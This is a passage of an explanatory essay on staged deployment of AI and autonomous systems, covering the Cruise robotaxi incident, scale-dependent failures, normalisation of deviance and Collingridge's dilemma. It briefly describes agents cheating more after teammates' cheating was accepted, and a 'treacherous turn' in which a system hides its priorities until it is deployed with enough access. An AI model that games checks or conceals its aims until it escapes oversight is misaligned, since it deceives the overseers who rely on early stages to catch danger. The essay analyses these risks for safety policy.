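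Cruise's staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that after hitting anything that might be a person, a car should wait for a human to look, a rule that doesn't depend on predicting the exact sequence of events. The failure was unforeseen, but a team that had worked through what a car should do after a collision could probably have foreseen it.

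This kind of collision was also rare. Cruise (2023) estimated in its recall report that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A trial of one million miles would have had a 1% to 10% chance of revealing it.

Stopping the fleet took much longer than discovering what had happened. By 3:45 the next morning, Cruise's crisis team had received a message saying that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 people at the company knew by the time it met regulators, but it did not volunteer the fact. It also kept the rest of the fleet running, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". California's Department of Motor Vehicles says Cruise did not mention the dragging at their first meeting, and it saw the full video only in the middle of the month.

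On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the order in effect returned it to an earlier stage. Two days later, the company decided to pause its driverless cars everywhere. According to NHTSA (2023), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software in up to 950 vehicles and sent a corrected version over the air to its supervised test cars. The chief executive resigned and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

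The small fleet limited the harm possible in those three weeks. If the cars drove 100,000 miles a day, the chance of another such collision over 22 days would be between 2% and 20%. A million cars driving 30 miles a day each would have had between 7 and 66 such collisions in the same period.

Few people depended on the service, and passengers could take an ordinary taxi instead. NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the state had allowed 300 driverless cars in the city and halved the number in August, after one collided with a fire engine. The case shows that a regulator can return a company to an earlier stage of deployment overnight, and that a company can delay this by controlling what the regulator knows. It doesn't show how quickly California would have acted if half the city's commuters had depended on the service.

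### Failures that a small release cannot produce

Some failures depend on how many copies of a system are running. Suppose any two copies of an agent have a one-in-a-million chance each day of interfering with each other, perhaps by undoing each other's changes to a shared file. A hundred copies form 4,950 pairs, so the problem occurs about once in 200 days. Ten thousand copies form about 50 million pairs, so it occurs about 50 times a day. Running 100 times as many copies therefore produces 10,000 times as many failures. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often when they saw that teammates' cheating had been accepted, which likewise suggests that a trial with one agent per customer could miss a serious problem.

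People also change their behavior as a system is used more widely. Someone who files false insurance claims has little reason to study a model that handles 1% of an insurer's claims, but has good reason to once it handles all of them.

Developers can partly answer this objection by releasing the system to everyone in one company or town, where its copies interact about as often as they would at full scale and people have a reason to exploit it. They can also simulate thousands of agents working together. Neither method reproduces effects that need a whole market, such as every customer of a failed model looking for a replacement on the same morning.

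One model's clean record does not show that a more capable model is safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share people's aims during training but reveals different priorities once it is deployed and capable enough. Such a system could pass every early stage. Small releases involve real users, so a model would find them harder to recognise than artificial tests. But if it behaved well until it had enough access to succeed, no length of clean operation before then would reveal the danger. Developers would have to start each more capable model at the first stage again and limit its permissions whatever its record.

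### Failures too severe to learn from

Gradual deployment reveals unforeseen failures by letting some of them happen. Grey and Segerie point out that this is useless against a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, because nobody could apply the lesson. A less extreme failure can also be too harmful to allow even once. Releasing a model to only 1% of customers would make it less likely that someone who would use it to start an epidemic had access, but if such a person did get access, the epidemic would be just as bad.

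Developers therefore have to deal with these failures before the first stage, by testing models, restricting their permissions and refusing to release those they can't make safe. These measures work only for dangers someone has thought of. But severe failures sometimes have mild forerunners, such as the harmless valve failure at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident. A small release can produce similar warnings, which help only if someone acts on them.

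### Shorter stages and ignored warnings

Competition gives developers a reason to shorten each stage of deployment. A failure that occurs once in four weeks on average has a 63% chance of appearing in a four-week stage, but only a 22% chance in a one-week stage. A developer can make up for the shorter stage by having four times as many people use the system. But more users don't help reveal harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's emotional dependence or a clerk's loss of skill, which may take months to show.

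Rushing deployment can also hurt the company that does it. Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, for commercial and publicity reasons, and the events that followed led the company to lose its driverless service. But a firm that expects its rivals to rush may still prefer that risk to launching late, which is an argument for regulators to set minimum deployment stages for all firms.

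A long stage doesn't help if people stop taking warnings seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had recorded erosion of the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years, and each flight that survived made the erosion seem more acceptable. Engineers who wanted to delay the launch had to prove that it was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

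Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, name four mechanisms behind this drift:

- Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- People take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- The division of an organisation into teams and ranks keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

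They argue that all four are present at the leading AI companies, and that each model a company deploys without catastrophe makes it harder to argue that the next one should meet stricter standards.

This drift would also undermine the bootstrapping result, which depends on an accurate count of failures. Suppose a clerk catches a claim with a missing line and corrects it. If the insurer logs this as a success of its checking procedure, the record shows no failure and confidence rises. If it logs a failure of the model, the argument no longer supports widening the release. Bishop and colleagues note that engineers would usually prefer to count every failure that could have caused an accident, but that serious accidents may be the only ones reliably recorded.

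Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no proof that AI companies are drifting. Revised safety policies and departing safety researchers fit their account, but they also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose telling the two apart by checking whether companies change their policies after new safety findings or after competitors' moves. Until someone does this, the theory is a good reason for precautions but weak evidence about what is happening inside any particular company.

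Barkett and colleagues' main recommendation for staged releases is to require positive evidence of safety before each step. If a release instead widens automatically unless someone shows that it has failed, anyone with doubts has to argue against a schedule. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had only an impression to set against good scores, and OpenAI went by the scores. Barkett and colleagues would also give the power to halt a release to people who don't answer to those who want to ship.

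### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, the technology is so embedded that controlling it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British inquiry that considered dust from unsealed roads the most serious problem with motor cars.

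A staged release breaks one large version of this dilemma into several small ones. Each stage buys some information and adds some reliance. Suppose a group of insurers handles 10,000 claims a day between them, and their shared model has an unforeseen failure that strikes once in 100,000 claims. They widen its use in three stages of 30 days:

| Share of claims | Claims in the stage | Chance that the failure has appeared by the end |
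|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 3% |
| 10% | 30,000 | 28% |
| 100% | 300,000 | 96% |

The first two stages would probably miss the failure, and the third would probably reveal it. The harm would then depend on whether the insurers still had their clerks. Insurers that keep their clerks for a month or two after full use begins can switch the model off and carry on, at least slowly, but those that let them go on the first day can no longer do without it. Use and reliance usually grow together, but an organisation can delay reliance by paying for its old way of working a little longer.

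Let p be the failure rate and N the number of tasks a day. On average, learning outruns reliance if:

1 / (p × N) + days to notice the failure < days until the fallback stops working

At full use, the insurers would wait ten days on average for the first failure. If they need 20 days to notice it and their fallback lasts 90 days, they would notice it while the fallback is still available. For a failure that occurs once in ten million claims, the average wait is 1,000 days, so they would need to maintain the fallback for about three years. Pooling reports with other users of the same model would shorten the wait, because each user would learn of failures at all the others.

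The inequality applies only to failures that a single customer can survive and recognise. If people misread a failure as a success, as OpenAI did with its ratings, there is no definite time by which they will notice it. Replacing the model also restarts the wait to notice any failure the new version introduces, while the clerks continue to forget how to do the old work.

Collingridge advised people to choose options whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives open even at some cost, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. By this standard, an insurer should prefer a slightly worse model that it can replace in a week to a better one that it can't. Following this advice can put the insurer at a disadvantage, because a competitor that keeps no clerks and no second supplier can charge less until something goes wrong.

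The case for gradual deployment also counts against publishing a model's parameters early, since nobody can recall the copies. A developer that intends to publish them can first offer the model as a hosted service for some months and look for failures while it can still switch off every copy.
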